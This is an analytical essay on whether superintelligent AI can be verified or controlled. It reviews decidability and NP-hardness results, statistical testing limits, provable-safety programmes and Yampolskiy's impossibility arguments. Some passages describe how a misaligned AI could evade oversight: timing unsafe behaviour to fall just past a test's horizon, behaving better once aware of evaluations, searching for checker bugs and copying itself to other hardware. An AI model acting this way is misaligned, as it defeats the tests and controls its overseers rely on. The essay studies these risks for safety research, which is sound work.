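A gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program correctly. Pérez-Acle separates the programs it *must* allow, O, from the larger set of programs that comply with the rule, P. The gatekeeper succeeds if the set A that it actually allows satisfies

O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

The gatekeeper then allows every program it must allow and no forbidden ones. A gatekeeper that always answers can do this exactly when some decidable set lies between O and P. If the gatekeeper is allowed to never answer for some programs, it is enough that exactly the programs in A have certificates.

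The task is therefore impossible if people insist on running every safe program, because O then equals P, but it may be easy if they need only programs of a form that a checker can recognise. Pérez-Acle gives working examples. The eBPF verifier, which protects the core of an operating system, admits only extensions it can prove safe, and the Ethereum blockchain limits the computation each transaction may use.

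A crude list of allowed machines can exclude many safe ones, though a better list would exclude fewer. Pérez-Acle examined every possible machine of a very simple kind with three, four or five states, and allowed only those that contained no forbidden operation. This list included 71.9% of the safe three-state machines but only 47.3% of the safe five-state ones.

For superintelligence, O would need to contain at least one system worth having. Whether a checkable list could include such a system depends on what engineers can build.

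### Neural networks

The leading AI systems are neural networks, and some networks contain no loops. In a feed-forward ReLU network, numbers pass once through a series of layers, each of which computes weighted sums and replaces negative results with zero. Such a network always finishes, so the halting problem doesn't arise. Agarwal (2026) argues in *No Certificate for Alignment* that certifying such a network's alignment is still intractable.

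The argument builds on a 2017 result by Guy Katz and colleagues that verifying simple properties of these networks is NP-complete. Roughly, a verification method that was fast for every network would give a fast way to solve a huge family of difficult puzzles, contrary to the conjecture that P ≠ NP. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that verification remains NP-complete even when each layer has only four units, provided that the network can have many layers.

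Agarwal's result applies to a checker that is sound, runs in a reasonable time on every network, covers every possible input and never rejects an aligned system. Dropping any one of these demands makes the others achievable. The tools Reluplex and Marabou answer some questions about networks exactly but can take exponentially long, while α-β-CROWN is fast and sound but certifies only a limited range of inputs. Agarwal also proves that verification is undecidable for networks that can carry out any computation, but notes that deployed language models are not strictly of this kind because they have fixed context windows and finite precision. For them the relevant result is NP-hardness, which concerns the worst case.

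A second theorem in the paper, meant to hold even if P = NP, is that a fast, sound checker must reject some aligned systems because it can examine only finitely many inputs. Agarwal illustrates it with a system that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number exceeds a threshold. The system counts as aligned if its threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 behave identically except on inputs between those values, so a tester who tries no input there can't tell them apart.

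But anyone who can read the threshold can tell them apart immediately. The proof assumes that the checker sees only outputs, although Agarwal's definition gives the checker the whole system. α-β-CROWN reads a network's weights and can certify infinitely many inputs at once. The theorem therefore limits outside testers, such as a regulator who can query a model but can't inspect it. Reading a large model's weights may not help much in practice, since people understand them poorly, but the theorem doesn't show that.

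### Tolerating a small error rate

Yao (2025) makes the strongest claim about imperfect safety in *The Alignment Trap*, which is that verification remains intractable even when people accept a small error rate. Yao takes a logical formula with m true-or-false variables and builds a system whose m input bits set the values of those variables. The system acts safely if the values make the formula true, and unsafely otherwise. It is perfectly safe exactly when the formula is true for all values, and no fast method can recognise every such formula unless P = NP.

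Yao extends the proof to allow a tolerated error rate by observing that an imperfect system of this kind fails on at least one of its 2^m inputs. The proof therefore still works for any tolerance below 2^-m. But a tolerance that small doesn't allow even one failing input, so it amounts to requiring perfect safety. With 20-bit inputs, for example, the theorem covers only tolerances of less than one failure among all 1,048,576 possible inputs.

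Yao then says, incorrectly, that a practical requirement, such as one failure in a billion, falls within the intractable range for any sufficiently complex system. As inputs get longer, 2^-m shrinks, and at 30 bits it drops below one in a billion, so the theorem doesn't cover that tolerance for inputs of 30 bits or more. With 29 bits or fewer, a tester could try every input, since there are at most 537 million. It may still be hard to decide exactly which side of a threshold a system falls on, but a tester who leaves some margin can use random samples.

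Yao also offers a general theorem that impossibility results for perfect safety carry over to every positive error rate. The proof mistakenly treats the systems with an error rate of at most 1%, say, as a subset of those with an error rate of at most 0.1%, when the reverse is true. According to the theorem, acceptably safe systems have "measure zero", so a random draw would almost certainly never find one. Yet when Yao sampled 50,000 simple systems, 186 of them (0.372%) had a hazard probability below the chosen limit of 1%.

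Testing for rare failures is nevertheless expensive. Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of cases, and a tester draws n cases independently. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3,

and since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. A tester who sees no failures in n tests can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Three hundred clean tests support a bound of one in a hundred. A bound of one in a billion needs about three billion.

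At a thousand tests a second, three billion tests take 35 days. If each test is a task that lasts an hour, they take about 340,000 years of machine time, though many machines could share the work. Even a failure rate of one in a billion may be too high. Yao calculates that a system with that rate, making a thousand decisions a second, would fail about every 11.6 days.

The bound also holds only for the conditions tested. A million rewordings of one question are not a million independent tests, and a system that behaves well only until 2030 would pass every test before then. Testing can also change behaviour. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an experiment in which models trained on texts describing safety evaluations then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. This suggests that knowing about evaluations can make a model look safer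 than it is.

### Systems that look for the exceptions

Programmers often accept methods that are terrible in the worst case because the worst case is rare. Yao argues that they can't rely on this with a highly capable AI system, because a system with bad aims would search for the worst cases instead of meeting them by chance. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) contains a similar argument, that a score of 99.9% is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed.

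This is a strong argument against relying on averages. In Pérez-Acle's simulation, a 128-step test caught every unsafe program, but anyone who knew about the test could write a program that waits until step 129 to do anything unsafe. A failure that random testing would find once in a billion cases could happen on the first day if the system is looking for it. The argument presupposes that the system has bad aims, but a safety check exists for that possibility, so it can't depend on the system's aims being good.

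It is a much weaker argument for impossibility. A hostile system gains from the theorems only if the checker sometimes errs by allowing something dangerous. If the system submitted programs like Contrary to a sound checker that refuses by default, the checker would refuse them all. The system would do better to look for a bug in the checker or a gap in the definition of harm, and undecidability has nothing to do with either. Großmann, who thinks alignment can't be guaranteed in open-ended use, agrees that worst-case results don't rule out success in restricted settings.

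If a government agreed to lift a moratorium once developers had measured a low enough failure rate, it would be relying on evidence that a hostile system could make worthless. The government could instead require a proof about one particular design, and none of these theorems would make that condition impossible to meet.

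## The reply that systems can be built to be provable

The theorems described so far concern checkers that must judge any program they receive. Builders can instead run only programs that come with a proof. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) develop this reply in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, but argue that it is still possible to build one that provably is.

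### The judge and the verifier

Melo and colleagues divide alignment into two tasks. Outer alignment means expressing what people want as a mathematical function, and inner alignment means ensuring that a system follows that function. They concentrate on inner alignment and assume that a judge function J already exists. J takes an input i and an output o and returns TRUE if the output is acceptable. Every input has at least one acceptable output. A model M is aligned if J(i, M(i)) is TRUE for every i.

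A verifier would take the code of any model and of the judge, and determine whether the model is aligned. Melo and colleagues construct an adversarial model to defeat a proposed verifier. The model behaves normally except on one input, where it runs the verifier on its own code and contradicts the verdict, much as Pérez-Acle's program Contrary does. They acknowledge that they are rephrasing established results, chiefly Rice's theorem.

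### Building from proven parts

The constructive proposal resembles a system of axioms. Engineers start with a finite set of components that have some desired property and a finite set of operations that preserve it. Anything they build by applying those operations finitely many times also has the property, so a short starting list yields infinitely many systems proven to have it.

The paper's worked example is halting. Each layer of a feed-forward network does a fixed amount of work, so a network with any finite number of layers always stops. A recurrent network, which feeds its results back into itself, also stops if its designers fix the number of rounds in advance.

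A system built from aligned parts is not necessarily aligned. Melo and colleagues describe placing an aligned model between two translators, one that disguises a forbidden request as an innocent one and another that converts the answer back. The combined system is not acceptable, even though each part may be acceptable alone. The paper doesn't identify operations that would combine aligned language models into larger aligned ones, and leaves that to future work.

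If a model always halts and its inputs are L bits long, a verifier can determine whether it is aligned by running it on all 2^L inputs and applying the judge to each output. This is rarely practical, since even a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, which allows about 10^236 images. Melo and colleagues suggest checking whole regions of inputs at once, because common networks compute a linear function within each region, but a large network can have a vast number of regions.

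The fixed input length is essential, although the paper sometimes implies that halting alone makes alignment decidable. A program like Pérez-Acle's runs an arbitrary computation for n steps on input n and misbehaves only if the computation has halted by then. It can stop on every input, but if n can be any whole number, no algorithm can decide in general whether such a program is aligned.

### Replacing rejected outputs

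Melo and colleagues also propose a cheaper design, which checks only the outputs that the model actually produces.

```
Filtered(i):
    run M on i to get an output o
    if J(i, o) is TRUE, return o
    otherwise, return a default output that J accepts for i
```

Filtered is aligned whatever M is, even if nobody understands M, provided that M and the judge J always halt. Running J every time takes extra computation, and some useful answers are lost. AI companies already use learned filters to block harmful outputs, but these only approximate a judge and come with no guarantee.

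Putting the model in a loop can destroy the guarantee. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and is supposed to stop when it produces an end marker. It might never produce one, so developers set a maximum length. An agent adds an outer loop, in which the model acts, observes the result and acts again. If that loop never ends, a judge that waits for the final output never has anything to examine. If the judge examines each step separately, it may accept a series of steps that are harmful together, such as many small transfers that empty a bank account.

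A judge that remembers past actions can prevent some of this. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, shows that such a judge can enforce a cap on total transfers by keeping a running count. But a judge that can only allow or block each action beforehand can't ensure that every payment is eventually confirmed, unless it also blocks payments that would have been confirmed. It can't reverse a payment it has allowed if no confirmation comes.

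To make agents halt, Melo and colleagues would add a step counter or design the model so that it always settles into one of a few final states. They suggest a limit of around 2^80 steps, which a computer performing 10^18 steps a second would reach in two weeks, and about 32 final states, few enough for specialists to study individually. This makes alignment decidable, but checking it still takes a lot of computation, because an agent that receives L new bits at each of N steps has up to 2^(NL) possible histories.

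They also suggest giving the system a reward that shrinks over time,

U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that keeps rising with time t until it exceeds any possible reward. This is much weaker than a counter. A counter forces the system to stop, whereas a penalty gives it a reason to stop only if it is really pursuing U. Whether a trained system pursues the function its designers wrote down is the inner alignment problem, so the penalty assumes a solution to the problem that the paper is about.

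### World model, specification and verifier

The judge in this scheme checks inputs and outputs, but most harmful outputs are harmful only because of what happens next. A larger research programme tries to account for those consequences. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that building machines that provably meet human requirements is the only way to guarantee controlled artificial general intelligence. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, divide the task among three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the modelled world, or gives a reliable upper bound on the probability that it fails to.

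For example, a laboratory might use an AI system to design DNA sequences. The specification would require it to reject any sequence that could help produce a pathogen, and the world model would describe how molecular structures cause disease. The verifier would have to show that the risk from each approved sequence was below a set limit.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade possible versions of each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked.

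| Component | A weak version | A very ambitious version |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A trained simulator that nobody can interpret | A model proved consistent with the laws of physics |
| Specification | The intuitions of a group of human judges | A complete account of what people want in every context |
| Verifier | Improvised tests | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

Tegmark and Omohundro propose requiring an AI system to supply a proof that each action it recommends is safe, even if nobody understands how the system works. Finding such a proof may be extremely hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can check it, so people don't have to trust whoever or whatever found it.

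### What automated proof has changed

In 2024 the labour required for proofs was a serious objection to this programme. Dalrymple and colleagues conceded that verifying even simple properties of software took a great deal of specialised work, and hoped that AI would take over much of it. AI has since done so, and the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how advanced its mathematical abilities now are.

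Software verification has advanced too. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian technology site OpenNET, the proofs run to about 180 million lines and establish that no input of up to 64 megabytes causes a memory error. There are more than 2^500,000,000 possible inputs, far too many to test individually. The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that earlier automated testing had missed.

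This shows that a worst case of 2^L is a poor guide to how hard it is to prove something about a particular program. But what Claude had to prove was unusually clear, because Anthropic's researchers derived the specifications from existing tests and programmers largely agree on what a memory error is. The libraries are also conventional software, and nobody has a comparable proof that a leading language model will behave safely.

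Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, comes closer to AI safety by verifying the computations around a language model instead of the model itself. In a test on a controlled file system, a proof-checked guard blocked 67% of the unsafe actions Koomullil injected, compared with 28% for a simple list of forbidden patterns. The guard's rules did not cover the rest, so even perfect enforcement of those rules would not have blocked them.

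The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the wider programme since 2024, with a budget of £59 million according to its *Safeguarded AI* page. The original plan was to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in safety-critical work, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a verifying gatekeeper. Dalrymple cancelled the part that would have developed specialised AI for the purpose. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he said general-purpose models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway.

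*Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised plan for the programme from May 2026, moves £18 million from that work into tools for modelling and proof. Ammann concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and makes cybersecurity the first application. That choice has good precedent, since verified components in an earlier American military programme withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But cybersecurity is a more modest goal than proving a superintelligence safe, and the plan still lists as an open question whether leading AI models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

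### Who writes the specification

Critics object that the judge function assumes the hard part is already solved. Melo and colleagues agree that defining the function is the main practical difficulty. "Harm" is vague, and a measurable substitute may stop tracking harm once a powerful system optimises for it. Making proofs easier to construct doesn't solve this problem. Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a verification company, write in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved from constructing proofs to choosing specifications, models and assumptions. Nobody has defined safety for a superintelligence as clearly as mathematicians have stated the Riemann hypothesis, which fits in a sentence and has an agreed meaning even though it remains unproved.

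Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what a system should do. That is a fair defence against rival approaches, but not against someone who thinks every approach will fail. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect AI to help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict. People would still have to decide which specification was right, and might be relying on suggestions from the kind of system they were trying to control.

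The best reply from supporters of provable systems is that many useful specifications are narrow. Engineers might prove that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain pathogens, or that a chip stops working outside a permitted location or when its operator sends a signal. Control may need only these narrow specifications, which are easier to write than an account of everything people value. But a proof that one set of chips will switch off doesn't protect against a system that has copied itself to other chips.

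### The world outside the model

A proof about a system applies to the real world only as far as its assumptions hold there. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs did not cover. Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe general AI is feasible and warns that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when our understanding of physics changes.

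Physics seems to be the smaller problem. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that current theories are extremely accurate in familiar conditions, and that a specification could require the system to stay within them. But they acknowledge that even perfect physics would not be enough, because whether a molecule is toxic, for example, also depends on facts about human cells. People are even harder to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for a range of human behaviour and requiring the proof to cover all of it. But widening the range reduces the number of actions anybody could prove safe, since somebody might respond to almost any message by doing something terrible.

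A model can also include an estimate of how often it is wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error rate of one in a million, the guaranteed probability of safety is 99.9% after a thousand steps but only about 37% after a million. A system taking a thousand steps a second would reach a million in 17 minutes. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore propose short deployments followed by fresh verification, with monitors that look for signs that the model is wrong and a backup controller that can take over. In some cases the backup has to keep running the system rather than shut it down. A self-driving car, for example, can't safely switch off its controller in traffic.

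They also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible, because the system would be using one. But that model might exist only inside the AI system, in a form that nobody can read. A safety proof also has to cover every action the system may take, while an attacker needs to predict the effects of only one successful plan. Learned models that people can formally analyse would help, but *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still presents them as a vision supported by partial results.

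### Whether a provable system could be superintelligent

Some critics think that anything simple enough to verify would be too limited to count as superintelligent. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) argues that any formal system expressive enough for general intelligence will behave in undecidable ways. That claim is too broad, because a program can be capable of running any computation and still provably never perform a particular act. The objection also has a practical version, which Gumbau Mezquita calls a tension between safety and generality. Filters discard useful answers, and the preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) concedes that penalising long operation would reduce a system's capabilities.

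Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal avoids part of this objection because it restricts what a system may do but not how it reasons. In some fields, most of the system's ability would remain usable. For example, an AI system that could release only machine-checked proofs might still surpass every living mathematician. But nobody knows how to prove that a proposal in diplomacy or business is harmless, so operators would have to leave most of the system's ability in those fields unused, even if it were superintelligent.

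The reply therefore refutes the argument that undecidability makes control impossible, but it does not establish that control is possible. Melo and colleagues show that there are infinitely many provable systems, but possibly none of them is a superintelligence that anyone would want to use. The falling cost of producing proofs does weaken the case for treating today's failures as permanent, since in 2024 that cost looked like one of the main obstacles. A government that made a safety proof the condition for ending a moratorium would also have to decide which specification and world model the proof must use, and nobody has yet written adequate ones for a superintelligence.

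## Yampolskiy's argument that advanced AI cannot be controlled

The theorems about arbitrary programs wouldn't apply to systems built to be provable, but Yampolskiy's case against control doesn't depend on them. In the 2022 paper, he asks how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence". He answers that it can't, because every kind of control means giving up some safety or some control. He expanded the case in a 2024 book, *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable*.

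In the paper, Yampolskiy considers the hardest version of the problem, controlling a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He reasons that anyone who could control such a system could also control easier ones. That is true, but even if nobody can control a machine that rewrites itself without limit, somebody might still be able to control a superintelligence that can't rewrite itself.

### Four ways to stop a car

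Yampolskiy imagines a passenger telling a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car takes the words literally and stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it uses some common sense and stops when it safely can, perhaps on the shoulder. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and pulls in at the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it drives to a gym without waiting for an order, because it has decided that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

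Yampolskiy thinks none of the four types of control (explicit, implicit, aligned and delegated) gives people both safety and control. Explicit control is unsafe because people give ambiguous, foolish and malicious orders. Delegated control puts the machine in charge. Implicit and aligned control trade some safety for some control "without guaranteeing either". He also considers merging people with machines, but expects the human brain to become a bottleneck and the combined system to eventually stop using it.

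Yampolskiy argues that delegated control is also unsafe, mainly by criticising Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. People alive now (H0 in his notation) might find the values of this idealised humanity (H10000000) unacceptable, so a machine that served those values would in effect be replacing them with somebody else. The idealised humans might even decide that having children is wrong and let the species die out.

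That is a reasonable worry about Yudkowsky's proposal. To extend it to every superintelligent adviser, Yampolskiy claims that an adviser that shared our values would not be very useful. This is mistaken, because a doctor can want exactly what the patient wants and still be useful by knowing more about how to get it.

Yampolskiy concedes that losing control doesn't necessarily mean catastrophe. Babies are far better off with parents than without, he writes, but they aren't in charge. He objects even to a benevolent superintelligence because people would have lost their freedom. The University of Louisville's *Heading off catastrophe* quotes him as saying that there is no precedent for less capable agents staying in charge of more capable ones indefinitely.

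The paper has no separate proof for implicit or aligned control. After von Wendt and Ellen summarised it on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI risk, a commenter complained that it treats two extremes and dismisses everything in between. This gap is serious because most practical proposals fall within it. A car that stops on the shoulder takes away a few seconds of its passenger's control and may have saved several lives. If lawmakers decide in advance that cars must never stop in a traffic lane, a car that refuses to stop there is still within limits that people set.

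Yampolskiy also argues that malicious users create a dilemma. An AI system that doesn't resist them is dangerous, but if it does resist them, everyone else loses control of it too. However, a system can obey some people and not others, much as a bank vault opens only for authorized people. Choosing whom it should obey is a hard political problem, and hackers may bypass the restriction, but neither difficulty makes control impossible in principle.

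### The order to disobey

Yampolskiy's argument against explicit control is the part of the paper that most resembles a mathematical proof. He imagines giving the system the order "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has done what the order required. He concludes that the system is uncontrolled either way. He compares the order to "This sentence is false" and to the self-referential sentence that Kurt Gödel used in 1931 to show that some mathematical truths have no proof within a given formal system.

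The argument shows that no system can obey every order a person could give. That is also true of soldiers and dogs, and nobody concludes from it that armies can't control soldiers. An engineer could program the car to answer "Disobey!" with "invalid order" and keep driving, much as a calculator rejects division by zero. The passenger could still tell it to stop. Yampolskiy distinguishes "Disobey!" from an order that is merely impossible to carry out, such as "draw a four-sided triangle", but the difference hardly matters to the passenger, because even a better machine couldn't carry out either order.

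Yampolskiy has co-written much the same criticism. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) catalogue 44 results and mark how well each has been proved. They list the uncontrollability of AI as proved, though not rigorously, and only "under degenerate conditions". They explain that the proof covers only explicit control and applies equally to controlling humans, and even oneself. They call this counterintuitive and ask for more research on the other kinds of control.

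The LessWrong commenter was harsher, writing that the arguments are mainly about "grossly non-central semantics". Linda Linsefors, whose feedback appears with the summary, thought the summary highlighted some of the paper's weakest parts and undersold its best, a survey of impossibility results from other fields.

### Prediction, explanation and verification

Yampolskiy draws on more than a dozen fields, from control theory to economics. Several of the limits in the 2022 paper concern what people can know about a superintelligence, and he argues that nobody can control what they can't predict, understand or check. Brcic and Yampolskiy judge four of these limits as follows.

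| Result | What it is meant to rule out | How well proved |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictability | Predicting precisely and consistently what a superintelligence will do | Not rigorously, and it depends on how "superhuman" is defined |
| Unexplainability | Explanations of certain decisions that are both fully accurate and comprehensible | Not proved |
| Incomprehensibility | Complete human understanding of any fully accurate explanation of certain decisions | Not proved in Yampolskiy's version, though a related theorem by Arthur Charlesworth is |
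| Unverifiability | Verifying all proofs, programs and agents | Proved, as a consequence of Rice's theorem |

Yampolskiy argues that no person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence. Anyone who could would be able to make the same decisions and would therefore be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence.

This argument ignores how long prediction takes. In a 2026 interview on *Into the Impossible*, Yampolskiy said that an average person with pencil, paper and infinite time could probably work out anything. Such a person could predict the machine's decisions, but centuries late, and would not be its equal. The argument therefore rules out timely prediction, which is what matters for control. In a separate paper on unpredictability, Yampolskiy makes a related point using the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility,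 that the only way to find out what some programs do is to run them.

To control a system, operators need to predict what it will never do, not every decision it will make. Yampolskiy compares people to a chess player who sees two or three moves ahead and can't tell whether a grandmaster's move is brilliant or stupid. But even a beginner can predict that the grandmaster's bishop will never leave squares of its starting colour, because the rules don't allow it. Yampolskiy replies that a superintelligence can make any move the universe permits. The dispute then returns to whether engineers can build restrictions that hold, which the unpredictability proof doesn't address.

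His use of control theory has a similar weakness. The Good Regulator Theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby proved in 1970, is often summarised as the claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. Yampolskiy infers that people can't control a superintelligence because they can't model one. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the theorem covers only the simplest of the optimal regulators, and that a regulator can be good enough without being optimal. For example, a fuse protects a house from electrical fires without modelling the appliances in it.

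Yampolskiy argues that verification can make people more confident in a system but never completely certain, because every checker needs its own checker, without end. He notes that AI models have found security flaws that went unnoticed for 30 years in widely used software. He is right that complete certainty is impossible, and this applies to the small proof checkers that supporters of provable systems rely on, but it also applies to everything else people believe, including his own proofs.

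He said in the same interview that the halting problem is "not the concern", since designers could stick to programs that halt, and that refuting one of fifty impossibility results would leave his argument intact. Many weak lines of evidence can be convincing together, but most of these results rule out only perfect prediction, perfect explanation or perfect verification. Even taken together, they don't prove that anything less than perfection would be inadequate.

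### The perpetual safety machine

Yampolskiy has another argument that seems to avoid this objection, because it starts from a system that is *almost* perfectly safe. In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), he compared controlling a superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he considers as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. Developers would have to write the most complex software ever made, get it free of bugs on the first attempt, and keep it that way for a hundred years or more. *Designing for perpetual control* quotes another version of the argument from the same year, in which he stressed that the software would keep rewriting itself and that each rewrite would have to be as safe as the last.

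The arithmetic behind this is simple. If a system has a probability p of failing catastrophically in any year, the probability that it fails at least once in n years is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 0.1% a year, the chance of catastrophe is 9.5% over a century and 63% over a thousand years, and it approaches certainty as time goes on. Yampolskiy imagines a system that makes billions of decisions a minute, with a fatal error once in a billion decisions. At a billion independent decisions a minute, the chance of catastrophe within the first minute is 63%.

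Catastrophe is certain in the long run only if the yearly risk doesn't fall fast enough. The table shows what happens if the risk starts at 0.1% and then changes.

| Yearly risk after the first year | Within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | Certain |
| Rises by 1% of its value each year | 16% | Certain | Certain |
| Falls by 1% of its value each year | 6.1% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
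| Falls to 0.1% divided by the number of the year | 0.5% | 0.7% | Certain |

A system has some chance of lasting for ever if its yearly risks add up to a finite total and no single year's risk is 100%. In the third row the risks add up to 10%, so the chance of catastrophe never exceeds 9.5%. In the last row the total grows without limit, so catastrophe is certain eventually, but this has almost no practical importance because the chance doesn't reach one half for more than 10^300 years.

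Which row is realistic is an empirical question. The risk might fall as people gain experience and build better safeguards, or rise as the system becomes more capable and changes in ways that nobody checks. Yampolskiy expects it to rise, which seems plausible for a machine that rewrites itself without supervision. But the comparison with perpetual motion suggests that the risk cannot fall. Conservation of energy rules out perpetual motion whatever engineers do, but no known law of nature prevents a failure rate from falling.

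A ban also has to keep working. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that somebody breaks it and builds an uncontrolled superintelligence, it has the same 63% chance of failing within a thousand years. Anyone who rejects control because small risks accumulate needs a reason to think they would accumulate more slowly under a ban.

### The burden of proof

Yampolskiy says the burden of proof is on people who believe the control problem is solvable. He says only a mathematical proof that AI safety is at least theoretically possible would definitively disprove his findings.

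This is a weak argument about what to believe. Someone who has no proof that control is possible may also have no proof that it is impossible, and should then be unsure. Yampolskiy instead writes that no safe design for a superintelligence exists among all possible designs, a sweeping claim that needs its own proof. He quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks that early failures to solve a problem are little evidence that it is difficult unless they produce proofs of impossibility.

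It is also unclear what would change his mind. He predicts that every future safety mechanism will eventually fail, but a mechanism that works for fifty years doesn't count against the prediction. His "Fundamental Thesis of Security" includes the advice, "If your security system has not failed, just wait longer." He thinks a mathematical proof wouldn't give certainty either, because proofs can always contain errors.

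Yampolskiy's argument is much better as an argument about what to do. Drug companies must show that a medicine is acceptably safe before they sell it; regulators don't have to prove that it is dangerous. A company that wants to build something that might kill everyone should surely face at least as strict a rule. Yampolskiy said in 2026 that no laboratory or country even claims to know how to control a superintelligence. If he is right, the rule would forbid building one now. But it would only justify waiting until somebody shows that a superintelligence is acceptably safe, and it doesn't settle whether anybody ever will.

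### Whether anything less than certainty is enough

Most of the argument therefore depends on how safe a superintelligence would have to be. Yampolskiy writes that with existential risks "there is no such thing as partial safety". Others who argue that control is impossible set a similar standard. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider defines complete control as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements, and argues that it cannot be achieved. Under that definition, the conclusion is hard to dispute, but nobody has complete control of a car or a power station under it either.

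In *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, published in Scientific American, Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar at the University of California, Santa Barbara, describes raising the need for near-perfect solutions with Jan Leike, then head of AI safety at OpenAI. Leike replied that nothing in the real world is perfect, but some things are good enough and others aren't. Brcic and Yampolskiy accept that probabilistic guarantees are attainable, but ask how strong a guarantee would be enough. They compare the question to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite stake outweighs any probability, however small.

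A rule against any risk of extinction can't guide a decision, because every option carries some. Forgoing superintelligence might leave people less able to stop a pandemic or an asteroid. The decision has to depend on the size of the risk. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 80 million expected deaths, while a one-in-a-billion chance amounts to eight. It is hard to imagine a regulator approving the 1% risk. Someone who also counts the future generations that extinction would prevent will want a far lower limit, but still one above zero.

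Yampolskiy makes a stronger argument when he says that the limit on risk must be far stricter than for ordinary software. He points out that people can replace a stolen password but can't recover from extinction. Developers also have no reliable way to measure whether a superintelligence would meet a limit of one in a billion, or even one in a hundred. This is a strong objection to building one today, but it doesn't establish that control is impossible, because the objection would lose its force if developers learned to measure the risk.

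Yampolskiy doesn't consistently demand certainty. In *The Uncontrollability of AI*, a popular version of the argument, he says that a balance between human control and machine autonomy offers the best chance of protecting our species. He also implies that partial safety has value when he ends the 2022 paper by urging more funding for safety research, because people can make AI safer "in proportion to our efforts".

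### How the claim hardened

The claim has become more definite with repetition, starting in the paper itself. The abstract says that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled", but the conclusion says that a controlled superintelligence "by definition" cannot exist. The summary by von Wendt and Ellen omits "fully" and says the paper shows that humans cannot control self-improving general AI.

In Scientific American, Hunt wrote that "we now know there is no solution" to the control problem, citing the 2022 paper. He argued that any safeguard would be only probabilistic and that a superintelligence would exploit the smallest hole in it. He concluded that efforts to make AI safer just encourage reckless development. Yampolskiy disagreed, telling Hunt that such efforts might raise the chance of a controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%. Hunt suggested that one in a trillion to two in a trillion was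 more likely. Neither offered a calculation, but Yampolskiy's 1% estimate implies that he doesn't think he has proved control impossible.

More recent publicity leaves out these doubts. The description of the 2026 interview on Into the Impossible calls the problem "Mathematically impossible", and the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Man Who Proved We Can't Control AI* has the claim in its title. Readers who know only these versions could easily think there is a theorem about superintelligence comparable to Turing's theorem about halting, when the closest thing in the paper is the order to disobey.

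### What Yampolskiy wants governments to do

In 2022 Yampolskiy wrote that governments should consider limited moratoriums and partial bans on some kinds of AI. He also suggested that developers build collections of powerful but narrow systems, which would be easier to control separately. But by 2024 he was saying of general superintelligence that "the only way to win this game is not to play it".

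In the June 2026 interview on Into the Impossible, Yampolskiy called for a pause in frontier development "contingent on someone solving control". He said the pause will become a permanent ban if control is unsolvable, which he believes it is. If he is wrong, he expects to be enjoying utopia in ten years. He usually opposes government intervention, but makes an exception here because he thinks companies are building a replacement for humanity.

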